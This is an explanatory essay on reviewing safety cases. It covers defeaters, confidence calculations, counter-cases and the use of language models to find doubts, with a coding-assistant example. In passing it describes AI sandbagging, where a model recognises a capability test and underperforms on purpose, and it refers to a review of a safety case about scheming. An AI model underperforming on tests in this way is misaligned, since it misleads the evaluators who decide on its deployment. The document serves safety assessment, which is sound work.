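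Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electrician who has installed a new light. The case shows that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. A reviewer objects that any of the three might soon fail. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, which refutes one of the three possibilities. Nobody has yet examined whether the switch or the wiring might soon fail, so the objection remains unsupported, and so does the claim that the light is fine. The case should now be extended to cover future failures.

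Even if the electrician refuted all three possibilities, the published rules would not make the objection false. An "or" step makes the claim above it true if one of the possibilities is true, and otherwise leaves it unsupported. Treating the objection as false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, since the light could fail in a fourth way. To conclude that nothing will fail, someone must also judge that the list is complete.

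Eliminative argumentation therefore still has the problem with W. Goodenough and colleagues recognize this in their keypad example, where one defeater is that the developer may not have identified all the relevant design errors. The approach may prompt engineers to think of more ways the system could fail, but a developer who has refuted every reason for doubt on the list still relies on whoever wrote it not to have missed any.

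### Does refuting a defeater raise confidence?

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who work on assurance cases and found that 12 had used defeaters. They describe a disagreement over whether a case deserves extra credit when a defeater is resolved. On the "deductive perspective", resolving a defeater returns the case to where it stood before anyone raised the defeater. On the "defeasible reasoning" perspective, the case should get some extra credit for the work of finding and resolving the defeater.

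Goodenough and colleagues take the second position. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the "absence of doubt" and says it grows as people eliminate doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) illustrates this with made-up probabilities. In its example, refuting one defeater adds 0.08 to the confidence in a claim and refuting another adds 0.03, which suggests investigating the first one first. The calculation assumes that refuting a defeater raises confidence, so it is not evidence for that assumption.

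Bloomfield and colleagues are closer to the deductive perspective. They write that refuting a defeater removes the doubt and leaves the original case intact. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Bloomfield and different co-authors similarly expect that, in many situations, confidence will be effectively the same after dealing with the defeaters as it was before.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in C, and the other 10% includes a 2% chance that C is false because the assistant leaks passwords. If the network engineer rules that out completely, the assessor's confidence should rise to 90/98, or about 92%. An assessor who reached 90% without considering leaks should become less confident on hearing of D, then return to roughly 90% once D is refuted. A defeater that was never plausible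 does not change either assessor's confidence.

Refuted defeaters can also be evidence of how thoroughly a case has been checked. If capable engineers spend a month looking for missing hazards and every suspicion turns out to be false, the assessor has more reason to believe W than if nobody had looked. The three values do not capture this difference. Clarissa/ASCE treats each step as sound unless someone raises a defeater, so C is true both in a case that nobody has examined and in one where every defeater raised during a month of scrutiny was refuted. An assessor has to read the record of defeaters to tell the two cases apart.

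If assessors gave credit for every refuted defeater, authors could easily abuse the system. Some of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that an author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which might artificially increase confidence. H1 could become "the risk that the assistant destroys live customer data is too high", which the author then refutes with E1. The case would contain one more refuted defeater but no new information. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, also warns of "confidence-inflating" ones. If an author added ten trivial doubts to the keypad example and dismissed them all, 4|6 would become 14|16, but the same two doubts would remain. Assessors should therefore give credit for defeaters that could well have been true, and ignore how many there are.

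### Can any reviewer block a case?

Under the rules, a reviewer needs no evidence to make C unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby state that an argument no longer counts as valid or sound once a defeater is pointed at part of it. A reviewer can raise a doubt in a minute, but the developer might need weeks to refute it. A reviewer who wanted to stop the coding assistant could raise a new doubt each time the company answered the last one. The practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study complained that the search for defeaters has no clear stopping rule, unlike some other kinds of safety analysis.

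Philosophers discuss a related problem, the misleading defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* recounts a well-known case in which someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin was in the library. This gives anyone who hears it a reason to doubt that Tom was the thief. But his mother is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. One response is that a genuine defeater must survive all further evidence, and her statement does not.

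An assessor doesn't have all the further evidence. Suppose the engineer raised D because she had read that the same assistant leaked passwords at another company. Unlike this company, that one had connected the assistant to the internet. The report is true but misleading, and until someone checks the network, the assessor can't tell it from a report of a real danger. Holding up the case in the meantime is reasonable, because a few days' delay usually does less harm than a leak.

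An open doubt stops the assessor from accepting the case, but the chief executive still decides whether to deploy and can overrule the assessor, as long as everyone who reads the case can see it. The doubt must also bear on the claim it is aimed at. If a reviewer raised "the assistant writes ugly code" against W, the assessor could dismiss it at once, because ugly code is not a hazard. An indefeasible judgement has to withstand only credible new information. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can in principle raise doubts for ever, and stop when no further doubt is credible. Their later notation has a symbol for this, labelled "Assumed OK". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that the symbol marks a defeater whose resolution is obvious.

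Other researchers would let a doubt count by degrees. *Certus* (2025), a language for describing confidence in assurance cases, lets an assessor express low confidence in a defeater that is not very credible but that nobody can entirely rule out. Such a defeater lowers confidence in the claim above without making it unsupported. Herd, Kelly and colleagues use a logic that tracks belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. These methods prevent a single reviewer from blocking a case, but they make it easier to overlook a serious doubt. A 5% chance that the assistant leaks passwords might lower confidence in C only slightly, yet the company might still be unwilling to launch until someone had checked. Degrees of confidence are more useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first than for deciding whether to leave one unanswered.

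The greater danger may be letting the wrong people dismiss a doubt. If the team that built the assistant can close D by calling it implausible, the rule that an open doubt blocks the case gives no protection. The ministry team in charge of the Nimrod similarly rated the fire hazard "tolerable" itself. *Defeater Cards* asks for a written record of each defeater's rationale, its severity and the assumptions behind the assessment, and considers this especially important when someone dismisses a defeater. If the company dismissed D because the assistant had no outside connection, a reviewer could see from the record that D needs reopening once the company adds one.

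## How do assessors find defeaters and test the evidence?

The rules only determine what happens to the case once someone has raised a doubt, so none of them would have led the engineer in the coding-assistant example to think of the leaked passwords. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards, which engineers search for systematically and record. Assessors should do the same with the ways an argument could fail.

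*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes such a search step by step. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. After the structured part of the review, they went back to these lists and found a few significant points they had never followed up.

### Settle what the case covers

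An assessor can't look for reasons that a claim is false without knowing what it means. The DeepMind reviewers recommend getting several things from the developer at the start: the decision that the case supports, an exact definition of safety, a description of the system and its surroundings, and the period for which the case is valid. For the coding assistant, the assessor might ask:

- What counts as "acceptably safe"? If the company has set no limit on lost data, two assessors could agree about all the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts.
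- Is "the assistant" only the model, or also the tools, memory, permissions and filters around it?
- Which live systems can it reach, and who checks what it does there?
- Does the case still hold after the supplier updates the model? What behaviour, if someone saw it, would end the case's validity?

A question the developer can't answer is already a defeater. The assessor should also check for harms that fall between the developer's categories. A developer that treats malicious staff and malfunctioning software as separate topics may overlook an angry employee who exploits a fault in the assistant.

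To help decide how demanding to be, the reviewers considered how severe the harm could be, how often the system would have the opportunity to cause it, and how easily people could step in. An assistant that works on live systems is hard to stop in time, because it can delete a database before anyone can intervene.

### List the routes to harm before reading the developer's list

Next, the assessor lists the ways the system could cause harm before looking at the developer's list, because someone who has just read about destroyed data and exploitable flaws will tend to think of variations on those two. The assessor then compares the two lists to test W, the side-claim that H1 and H2 cover all the hazards. Any credible route to harm that only the assessor has listed is a defeater of W.

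The DeepMind reviewers looked for two kinds of pathway to harm. In a "harm-materialisation" pathway, the system causes the harm directly, as when the assistant deletes live data. In a "precursor" pathway, it first weakens a safeguard. For example, programmers may find that the assistant's changes are nearly always good and stop reading them carefully. Months later, a new version of the assistant could add a security flaw that a careful reader would have caught. Reviewers would miss this if they listed only what could go wrong on the first day.

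Outsiders can help list defeaters. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for autonomous systems on behalf of Britain's defence laboratory, held two workshops on defeaters. Defence staff attended, along with experts from the United States and Germany.

### Question every step and side-claim

The assessor now starts to work through the argument itself. In the DeepMind review, two people each took one branch of the argument, questioned every element of it and then criticised each other's work.

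For any step, the assessor can ask whether everything below it could be true while the claim above it is false. If so, the step lacks a statement needed to rule that out. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer identifying this statement to just marking the step as weak. One statement missing from the step between the clean trial and H1 is that programmers will give the assistant the same kinds of task after launch as they did in the trial. The claim that they won't is a defeater. The company can respond by adding the missing statement as a side-claim and supporting it with evidence, or by running a better trial.

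Assessors also ask whether the company tested the version it plans to release, and whether its method of detecting failures could have missed one. In E1, the testers might have looked only for deleted tables and overlooked a table that the assistant had filled with wrong values.

Assessors can borrow questions from philosophy to test common patterns of reasoning. Douglas Walton catalogued such patterns, or "argument schemes", each with critical questions that a sceptic should ask. Tangming Yuan and Tim Kelly proposed using these schemes to write and review safety arguments. E2 relies on expert opinion, and Walton's questions for that scheme include whether the person is an expert in the relevant field, whether they are trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether evidence supports the opinion. The company's security engineers may know web applications well but database permissions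 badly, or they may report to the manager who wants to launch.

Lists of known defeaters serve a similar purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues divide defeaters into flaws in the reasoning, such as generalising from a single case, and mistakes about how the system behaves or what it depends on. They expect a strict method of building arguments to prevent some of the reasoning flaws. Finding mistakes about the system requires people who know it. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British club of safety engineers, concentrates on topics where its working group sees poor practice.

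Greenwell and colleagues published a formal taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments in 2006, and Gohar and colleagues published one of real-world defeaters in 2025. *Defeater Cards* draws on both to suggest labels for defeaters, such as logical, evidence-based and contextual. For the coding assistant, an objection to the step from H1, H2 and W to C would be logical, and incomplete trial logs would be evidence-based. A plan to run the assistant at night, when nobody is on call to restore a database, would be contextual. The labels make it easy to notice if all of an assessor's doubts after a week's work are about evidence.

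Critical questions and taxonomies are unlikely to reveal the leaked passwords because they help assessors find familiar weaknesses in arguments. To find a new hazard, assessors need to know what the assistant can access and what it can do.

### Look for real counter-examples

Many steps depend on a general explanation of why one thing follows from another, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a theory. If the theory is well established, such as the one that explains what a standard software testing method can prove, the assessor checks that it suits the system and that the developer has met its conditions. Other theories are implicit, and the assessor has to write them down before testing them.

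Suppose the company argues that deleted data would do little harm because it keeps backups. This assumes that backups survive whatever destroys the live data. An assessor can test that assumption by looking for real events that contradict it, such as the PocketOS incident, in which the backups were reportedly lost along with the database. The DeepMind reviewers used the same method when they cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 to question whether severe harm requires great stealth.

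A single real case refutes a theory that allows no exceptions, and a developer will find it harder to dismiss than an imagined one. The developer can still reply that its own situation is different. If the company keeps its backups with another provider, under an account that the assistant can't use, it only needs the narrower theory that backups of this kind survive. It should put that theory into the safety case and show that its own backups qualify.

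### Separate what was measured from what it is taken to show

Bloomfield and Rushby use a story from the Second World War to illustrate how easily people confuse a measured claim, about what the evidence directly shows, with the useful claim they want to draw from it. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians in New York where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat averaged 1.11 bullet holes per square foot in the engines, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.73 in the fuselage. Of these three, the fuselage seemed to need armour most.

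The air force wanted to know about survival, but the measurements covered damage only on planes that had returned. The data showed that planes could fly home with heavy damage to the fuselage, and suggested that planes with heavy damage to the engines had not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where the returning planes had no holes.

An assessor can catch this kind of mistake by writing the two claims side by side and looking for words that differ, such as "damage" and "survival". For the coding assistant, the measured claim might be "the logs of 5,000 completed tasks show no destroyed data", but H1 covers all tasks, completed or not. If the programmers stopped the assistant whenever it seemed about to do something dangerous, and the logs leave out those tasks, the worst cases are missing from the trial's data, as they were from the bomber data.

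### Weigh the evidence

The evidence may be weak even when the claims match. Suppose the supplier of the coding assistant's underlying model tests whether the model can break into computer networks without help. The model fails, and the supplier concludes that it lacks this ability.

A confirmation measure expresses how much a piece of evidence favours a claim over its denial. The best known comes from the codebreaking work of the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing during the Second World War:

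weight of evidence = log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ]

C stands for any claim and E for the evidence. P(E given C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E given not-C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In the example, C is "the model can't break into networks without help" and E is the model failing the test. A model without the ability might still pass by luck, so suppose it would fail 90% of the time. The table compares two tests, using made-up probabilities and base-10 logarithms.

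| Test | Chance that a harmless model fails | Chance that a dangerous model fails | Ratio | Good's measure | Confidence in C, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 60% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 1.26 | 95% |

The model fails both tests, as one would expect of a harmless model. An assessor who asked only whether the result fits the claim would treat the tests as equally good. They differ only in how often a dangerous model would fail them.

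The ratio also equals the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the claim. Someone who was already 95% confident in C, which is odds of 19 to 1, would be nearly 97% confident after the weak test, but almost none of that confidence would come from the test. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how much it changes confidence or separates the claim from its denial, not by the final level of confidence.

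The opposite mistake is to read a high ratio as a high probability. Bloomfield and Rushby give the standard example of a test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it, though people asked to guess this chance say 85% on average. Similarly, an assessor who started out only 10% confident that the model lacked the ability would be 67% confident after the strong test.

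### What makes a failed test weak

A dangerous model might fail a capability test for at least three reasons. The test may be too narrow, for example because it covers only one type of network. The model may recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Or the model may have better tools, more time or more attempts in deployment than it had in the test.

Suppose these three problems are independent and have chances of 30%, 20% and 30%. A dangerous model then shows its ability only if it avoids all three, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.39. It fails to show its ability about 61% of the time, much as in the weak test. Fixing only one problem would still leave the test weak. Broadening the test enough to remove the narrowness problem entirely would reduce the 61% only to 44%, and the ratio would rise only to about 2. To get down to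 5%, the supplier would have to cut the chance of each problem to about 1.7%.

Repeating the test doesn't help much either. Whatever made a dangerous model fail the first time will probably make it fail again, so a second failure is about as likely whether or not the model is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general rule from the mathematics, which is to look first for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, and then for evidence of a different kind. After the model fails one test, the supplier would learn more by training a copy of it to do its best on similar tasks and testing that copy in the setting planned for deployment.

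Some results that seem to support a claim count against it. Good showed this with the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose one world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and a second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. This is about ten times more likely in the second world, so it is evidence that not all ravens are black.

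The same can happen in a capability test. If a harmless model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten easy tasks, it has about an 11% chance of solving none of them. If dangerous models score zero more often than that because some of them hide their abilities, a score of zero is evidence of danger.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting numbers on these probabilities, and prefer informal judgements such as low, medium or high. Their 2020 manifesto gives the example of a test oracle, a program that judges whether each test of a system has passed. The evidence for the oracle's soundness is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. A critic then asks whether the requirements have changed since, and learns that they have changed slightly. An assessor can see without any calculation that the old validation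 has no weight for the new requirements, because it would look the same whether or not the oracle handles them correctly.

Two of the DeepMind reviewers tried weighing evidence on a real case. They used five grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" instead of numbers, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They valued having to look at the evidence from different angles, but did not find the results directly useful and recommend the exercise only if time permits. This is two people's experience of one case, but it fits the manifesto's advice and suggests that the main benefit comes from asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require a formula.

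### Write a counter-case

The methods so far produce a list of separate doubts. Reviewers can combine some of these into a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is unsafe or that the safety case fails. The DeepMind reviewers took this idea from *Review and Challenge*, a 2020 guide by Bloomfield, Chozos and Sketsiou. They brainstormed possible counter-cases, chose the three most promising and developed each with claims, arguments and evidence.

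For the coding assistant, the top claim of a counter-case might be "the assistant will probably leak a live password within a year", with four subclaims:

- The assistant can read files that contain live passwords, as its access settings show.
- It sends extracts from files to an outside service when it looks up error messages, as the network logs show.
- Nothing removes passwords from these messages, as the network design shows.
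- At least one task in a million leads to a leak.

The company expects about 5,000 tasks a day, or 1.25 million in a year of 250 working days. If the last subclaim is true, the chance of at least one leak in the first year is at least 71%. At one leak in a million tasks, the trial of 5,000 tasks would have had only a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem, even if the testers had been looking for it.

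The reviewers have no evidence yet for the last subclaim, so the counter-case doesn't prove that the assistant is unsafe. But it narrows the dispute to one number, which the company can investigate by planting fake passwords in the files and counting how many the assistant sends out. The counter-case also shows how rare a leak must be before the company can ignore it, which a list that included "passwords might leak" would not have shown.

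A counter-case can show that the assistant is unsafe, which means C is false, or only that the company's argument fails, which leaves C unsupported. Showing that the argument fails is usually easier because the reviewers don't need to know how the system would behave. All three counter-cases in the DeepMind review were meant to show this kind of failure.

Reviewers who spend weeks on a counter-case may develop confirmation bias of their own, so their argument needs the same scrutiny as the developer's, including a search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive conservatism can lead people to pad cases with unnecessary evidence and even to reject good systems.

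### Record what you find

A search can produce dozens of doubts, and someone who was not involved may have to make sense of them years later. *Defeater Cards* (June 2026) proposes a one-page form for each. Its authors reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation, and arranged the form around six questions. For D, the engineer's defeater about leaked passwords, a card might look like this:

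| Heading | What the card records | Entry for D |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tags, type, version, date and status | D, version 1, missing hazard, open |
| What? | The part of the case in question, the defeater and its source | W. The assistant can copy passwords into messages to an outside service. An engineer noticed this while listing the services it can reach. |
| Why? | The reason for raising or dismissing the defeater, the assumptions behind it and its severity | One leaked password could expose customer data. This assumes that the assistant can read files with live passwords. Severe. |
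| Who? | The expertise of the people involved, and any automated tools | A network engineer, no tools |
| When? | The trigger, the frequency and the stage of the system's life | When the assistant looks up an error message, frequency unknown, after launch |
| Where? | The component and the operating conditions | The lookup tool, on machines with an outside connection |
| How? | Monitoring and fixes, their reliability and limits, and the risk that remains | Proposed filter for outgoing passwords, not yet tested, may miss unusual formats |

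*Defeater Cards* says that many defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." Filling in a card pushes people to be more specific. In one of the paper's two worked examples, the safety case for a drone assumed that combining several sensors would detect other aircraft more reliably than using one. The card records that badly calibrated sensors can make each other's errors worse, and that the drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. It also records a fix that keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Because the card lists radar clutter among the causes, a reviewer can see at once that the fix deals with only part of the problem.

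So far there is little evidence that the cards help. The authors filled in the two examples themselves and published twelve more cards, but they leave user studies to future work. They also acknowledge that a developer could fill in excellent cards for minor defeaters and leave out the serious ones. An assessor who has independently listed routes to harm can more easily notice such omissions.

### Can language models find defeaters?

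People have started to use language models to search for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on two safety cases for which human analysts had already written defeaters. One, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters, covers a drone's battery. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, without examples or a description of the system, and asked for every defeater it could find.

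In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 altogether, often because the analysts had questioned an unstated assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim about the collider described what happens when the protection system loses a 10 MHz signal. The analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might mislead the system, but GPT-3.5 did not generate this question. This is a serious weakness in an assessor's tool, because human readers are also likely to miss unstated assumptions.

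When Gohar and Lutz kept asking the model for more defeaters of the battery case, it produced five plausible ones that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might drain its battery dodging birds, which often attack drones. The model also produced repetitive and far-fetched suggestions, including budget constraints. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the study is better evidence that the approach can work than of how well today's models would perform.

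A model can write hundreds of defeaters in minutes, but someone then has to decide which are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 171 machine-written defeaters from an earlier project that challenged the collider case and a safety case for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where in the case the problem was, and why it mattered.

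The experts often disagreed. On Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their results were:

| Case | What is wrong | Where it lies | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Large Hadron Collider | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

When the experts scored the explanations of why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, they gave the same score to 42 out of 75, about as many as chance would predict. The two reviewers in *CoDefeater* agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.81, but they only had the easier task of deciding whether a machine's defeater matched one that a person had written.

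Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the scores from a defeater's wording and its place in the argument. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean no errors. The training used defeaters that the experts had agreed about, which are probably the clearer ones. More importantly, the scores measure how well someone has expressed a defeater, not whether it is true. For example, "A former employee could use an old login to misuse the assistant" is specific and reasonable, so it might get full marks even if the company cancels employees' logins the day they leave.

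Patrick Graydon of NASA, whom Rohlinger and colleagues cite, also notes that researchers in this area often use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions, which are different from flaws in an argument. He adds that a generic search for defeaters may not be able to replace proper safety analysis. For example, a good hazard analysis should have found the drone-dodging birds before anyone wrote the safety case.

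For now, language models are most useful for adding to a list of defeaters that people have already made. An assessor who reads a model's suggestions first may think more narrowly, just as they would after reading the developer's list. Because even an unsupported doubt can delay a case, a person should discard irrelevant suggestions before adding the rest.

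## Which doubts may remain, and can confidence be given a number?

Under Assurance 2.0, people can stop looking for defeaters once the judgement is indefeasible, meaning they are confident that no credible new information would change it. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this rule to both developers, who can then stop adding to the case, and assessors, who can stop examining it.

### Indefeasible does not mean certain

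An indefeasible judgement can still turn out badly. Suppose the company with the coding assistant keeps two backups of its live data with separate providers, and the assessor has accepted a very small chance that both fail in the same week. If both do fail, the company has been unlucky, but the assessor had already allowed for that. Suppose instead that both providers turn out to rent space in the same data centre, which nobody had considered. An assessor who knew this might have rejected the case, so the judgement was not indefeasible, even if the backups never fail.

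*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail on a mission, from uncertainty about the world, such as whether the evidence is conclusive. Spending more money can reduce both kinds of uncertainty but not eliminate them, so people have to choose a threshold that balances cost against confidence.

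A judgement is not indefeasible if someone has noticed a doubt and nobody has decided what to do about it. An assessor can catch this by reading the record of defeaters. A judgement is also not indefeasible if there may be serious doubts that nobody has thought of. The assessor can judge this risk only by how thorough the search for doubts was, and so can be confident and still be wrong.

### Grades of residual doubt

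Residual doubts may stay in a case only if their risk, the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity, is small enough. Assessors ignore these doubts when they check the logic of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it sounds odd to become confident that a system has no critical faults by ignoring doubts that might expose some. They justify it by requiring people to grade each doubt first.

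Suppose the company runs a scanner over the assistant's code changes, and a security engineer dismisses the warnings that look like false alarms. The grades might then apply as follows:

| Grade | Meaning | Example | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt poses a risk above the threshold. | The filter for outgoing passwords may miss a common format. | The developer must eliminate the doubt or reduce its risk. |
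| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together could exceed it. | The engineer may have wrongly dismissed a warning about a security flaw. | Someone must count these doubts and keep their total risk below the threshold. |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind together stay below the threshold. | The scanner has warned about untidy code. | The doubts can remain. |

Bloomfield and Rushby call a group of minor doubts "manageable" if its total risk is below the threshold. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment.

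They suggest that ten minor doubts might be acceptable but a hundred would not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the company will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance that C, the claim that the assistant is acceptably safe, is false, and each dismissed warning has a 2 in 100,000 chance of making C false. Ten dismissals add up to at most 1 in 5,000, which is within the limit. A hundred could add up to 1 in 500, which is twice the limit. The company reaches its limit at 50, although the fifty-first dismissal would look as reasonable as the first. If the scanner produces too many doubtful warnings, the company needs a better scanner or a different kind of check.

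### Adding up the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby also derive an upper limit on the probability that the top claim is false:

P(C is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Each term is the total probability of one type of doubt:

- **Deductiveness doubts** are about whether the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. For example, the argument about backups may cover the loss of either one but not of both.
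- **Evidential doubts** are small concerns that recur across a type of evidence, such as the engineer's mistaken dismissals.
- **Interior doubts** are about whether a logically valid step really applies to this system. For example, the written explanation of why the trial tasks resemble daily work may be thin. If the assessor suspects that the step is actually wrong, the doubt is too serious to leave in place.

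Bloomfield and Rushby derive the limit by considering how C could be false. They assume the worst, that C is false, if subclaims anywhere fail to guarantee the claim above them. This adds at most the probability of the deductiveness doubts. If the subclaims do guarantee the claims above them, and software has checked that the argument connects properly, C can be false only if some evidence or reasoning step is unsound. Assuming that C is false in those cases too adds the other two terms.

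Suppose the coding-assistant case has two deductiveness doubts, seven evidential doubts and one interior doubt, each with a probability of 2 in 100,000. The limit is then 0.00004 + 0.00014 + 0.00002 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

This calculation assumes that people have identified all the residual doubts. The leaked passwords would have added nothing to the total before the engineer thought of them. An assessor who reports "at most 1 in 5,000" should therefore say that the figure covers only known doubts.

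### Doubts that share a cause

The sum remains a valid upper limit even if the doubts are connected, because the chance that at least one of ten things goes wrong is never more than their chances added together. But a shared cause can make the estimates themselves wrong. If one engineer dismissed all ten warnings and misunderstands a certain type of flaw, all ten estimates may be too low. If the true probabilities are ten times higher, the total is 1 in 500 and the case should fail.

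A shared cause can also make failures happen together. The company might easily repair one security flaw but struggle with ten in the same release, so the combined harm could be much greater than ten times the harm of one.

The most serious mistake is to multiply the probabilities of failures that are not independent. If a filter and a network block each fail to stop a leak 1% of the time, and fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. If they run on the same server and nearly always fail because it is down, the figure is close to 1 in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a computer on which several tasks must not interfere with each other. One subclaim is that no task can take another's processor time, and another is that no task can touch another's memory. These are logically separate, but if the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces both, a single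 fault in it could make both subclaims false.

### Why anyone wants a number

A probability can appear inside a claim or describe someone's confidence in the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, explains the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine. If such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident in this one. The claim "the chance of a leaked password this year is below 1%" contains a probability about the assistant, and an assessor might be 90% confident that the claim is true. When a decision depends on a particular probability, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting it inside the claim and arguing for it there.

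Confidence in the argument still affects the overall risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula:

overall risk = P(argument is right) × risk if it is right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose a safety case gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a million per year. An assessor is 95% confident in the argument and thinks that the chance would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 2,000 per year, 500 times the case's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

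High confidence can also reduce the amount of testing needed. In a simplified calculation, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the chance that a system has a critical fault by the chance that a faulty system fails on any given use. Engineers might need to show that a reactor's protection system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. If they assume the system is faulty, they must demonstrate that rate by testing alone. With 90% confidence that it has no critical fault, they need to demonstrate only that it fails no more than once in 100 uses.

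Estimates of risk can mislead whether they are given in words or numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

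### Two simple rules and their failure

After the company deals with the leaked passwords, C depends on four claims: H1, H2 and H3, which cover destroyed data, security flaws and leaked passwords, and W, which says that these are all the hazards. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each. Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in C:

- The product rule multiplies the four numbers: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.
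- The sum of doubts adds up the four doubts of 0.05 and subtracts the total from 1, which gives 0.80.

The product rule assumes that the claims are independent. The sum of doubts gives a minimum that holds however the claims are connected. (Barrett and colleagues write that it also assumes independence, but this is a mistake.)

Both rules give lower confidence to larger arguments. If every step rests on four claims and the assessor is 99% confident in each claim at the bottom, the product rule gives 96% confidence one level up, then 85%, then about 50%, and less than 10% at the fourth level. Real safety cases are often larger than this, and airliners with such cases have excellent safety records.

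Worse, deleting part of the argument raises the result. If the company removed H3 and the tests of the password filter, the case would ignore leaked passwords, yet its score would rise to 0.86 under the product rule and 0.85 under the sum of doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied that deleting a necessary subclaim leaves a gap in the logic, so people must repair the argument and reassess their confidence. They are right, because W would now have to be the claim that H1 and H2 cover all the hazards, which the assessor knows is false. But the assessor would discover this by reading W, whereas the calculation would make the case look better.

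In August 2025 they added a note to their paper saying they no longer recommended either rule for general use. They had developed a more precise method that takes into account why the subclaims support the claim above them. The old rules treat all subclaims alike, and the product rule in its basic form just multiplies together the confidence in each piece of evidence and each assumption, whatever argument connects them.

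### Twelve methods put to the test

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in safety cases. Five use Bayesian networks, which model how probabilities depend on each other, and most of the others use theories of evidence that separate uncertainty from disbelief. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway altered the examples published with the methods and got implausible results from every method.

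One of these examples, which Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, has the same structure as the coding-assistant case. The top claim, that a system is safe, depends on the developer having eliminated two hazards and on the list of hazards being complete. With 85% confidence in the list, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway then reduced confidence in the list to 0.01%, and the result fell only to 86.4%. An assessor relying on the method would thus have approved a safety case whose list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete.

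In another example, the assessor had high confidence in 19 subclaims and very low confidence in a twentieth. Most of the methods still gave high confidence in the top claim, even though it depended on all 20.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods "require further validation before they should be recommended" as part of the basis for deploying a critical system. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway also found that people who propose such methods usually illustrate them with examples and seldom test them in experiments or against historical data.

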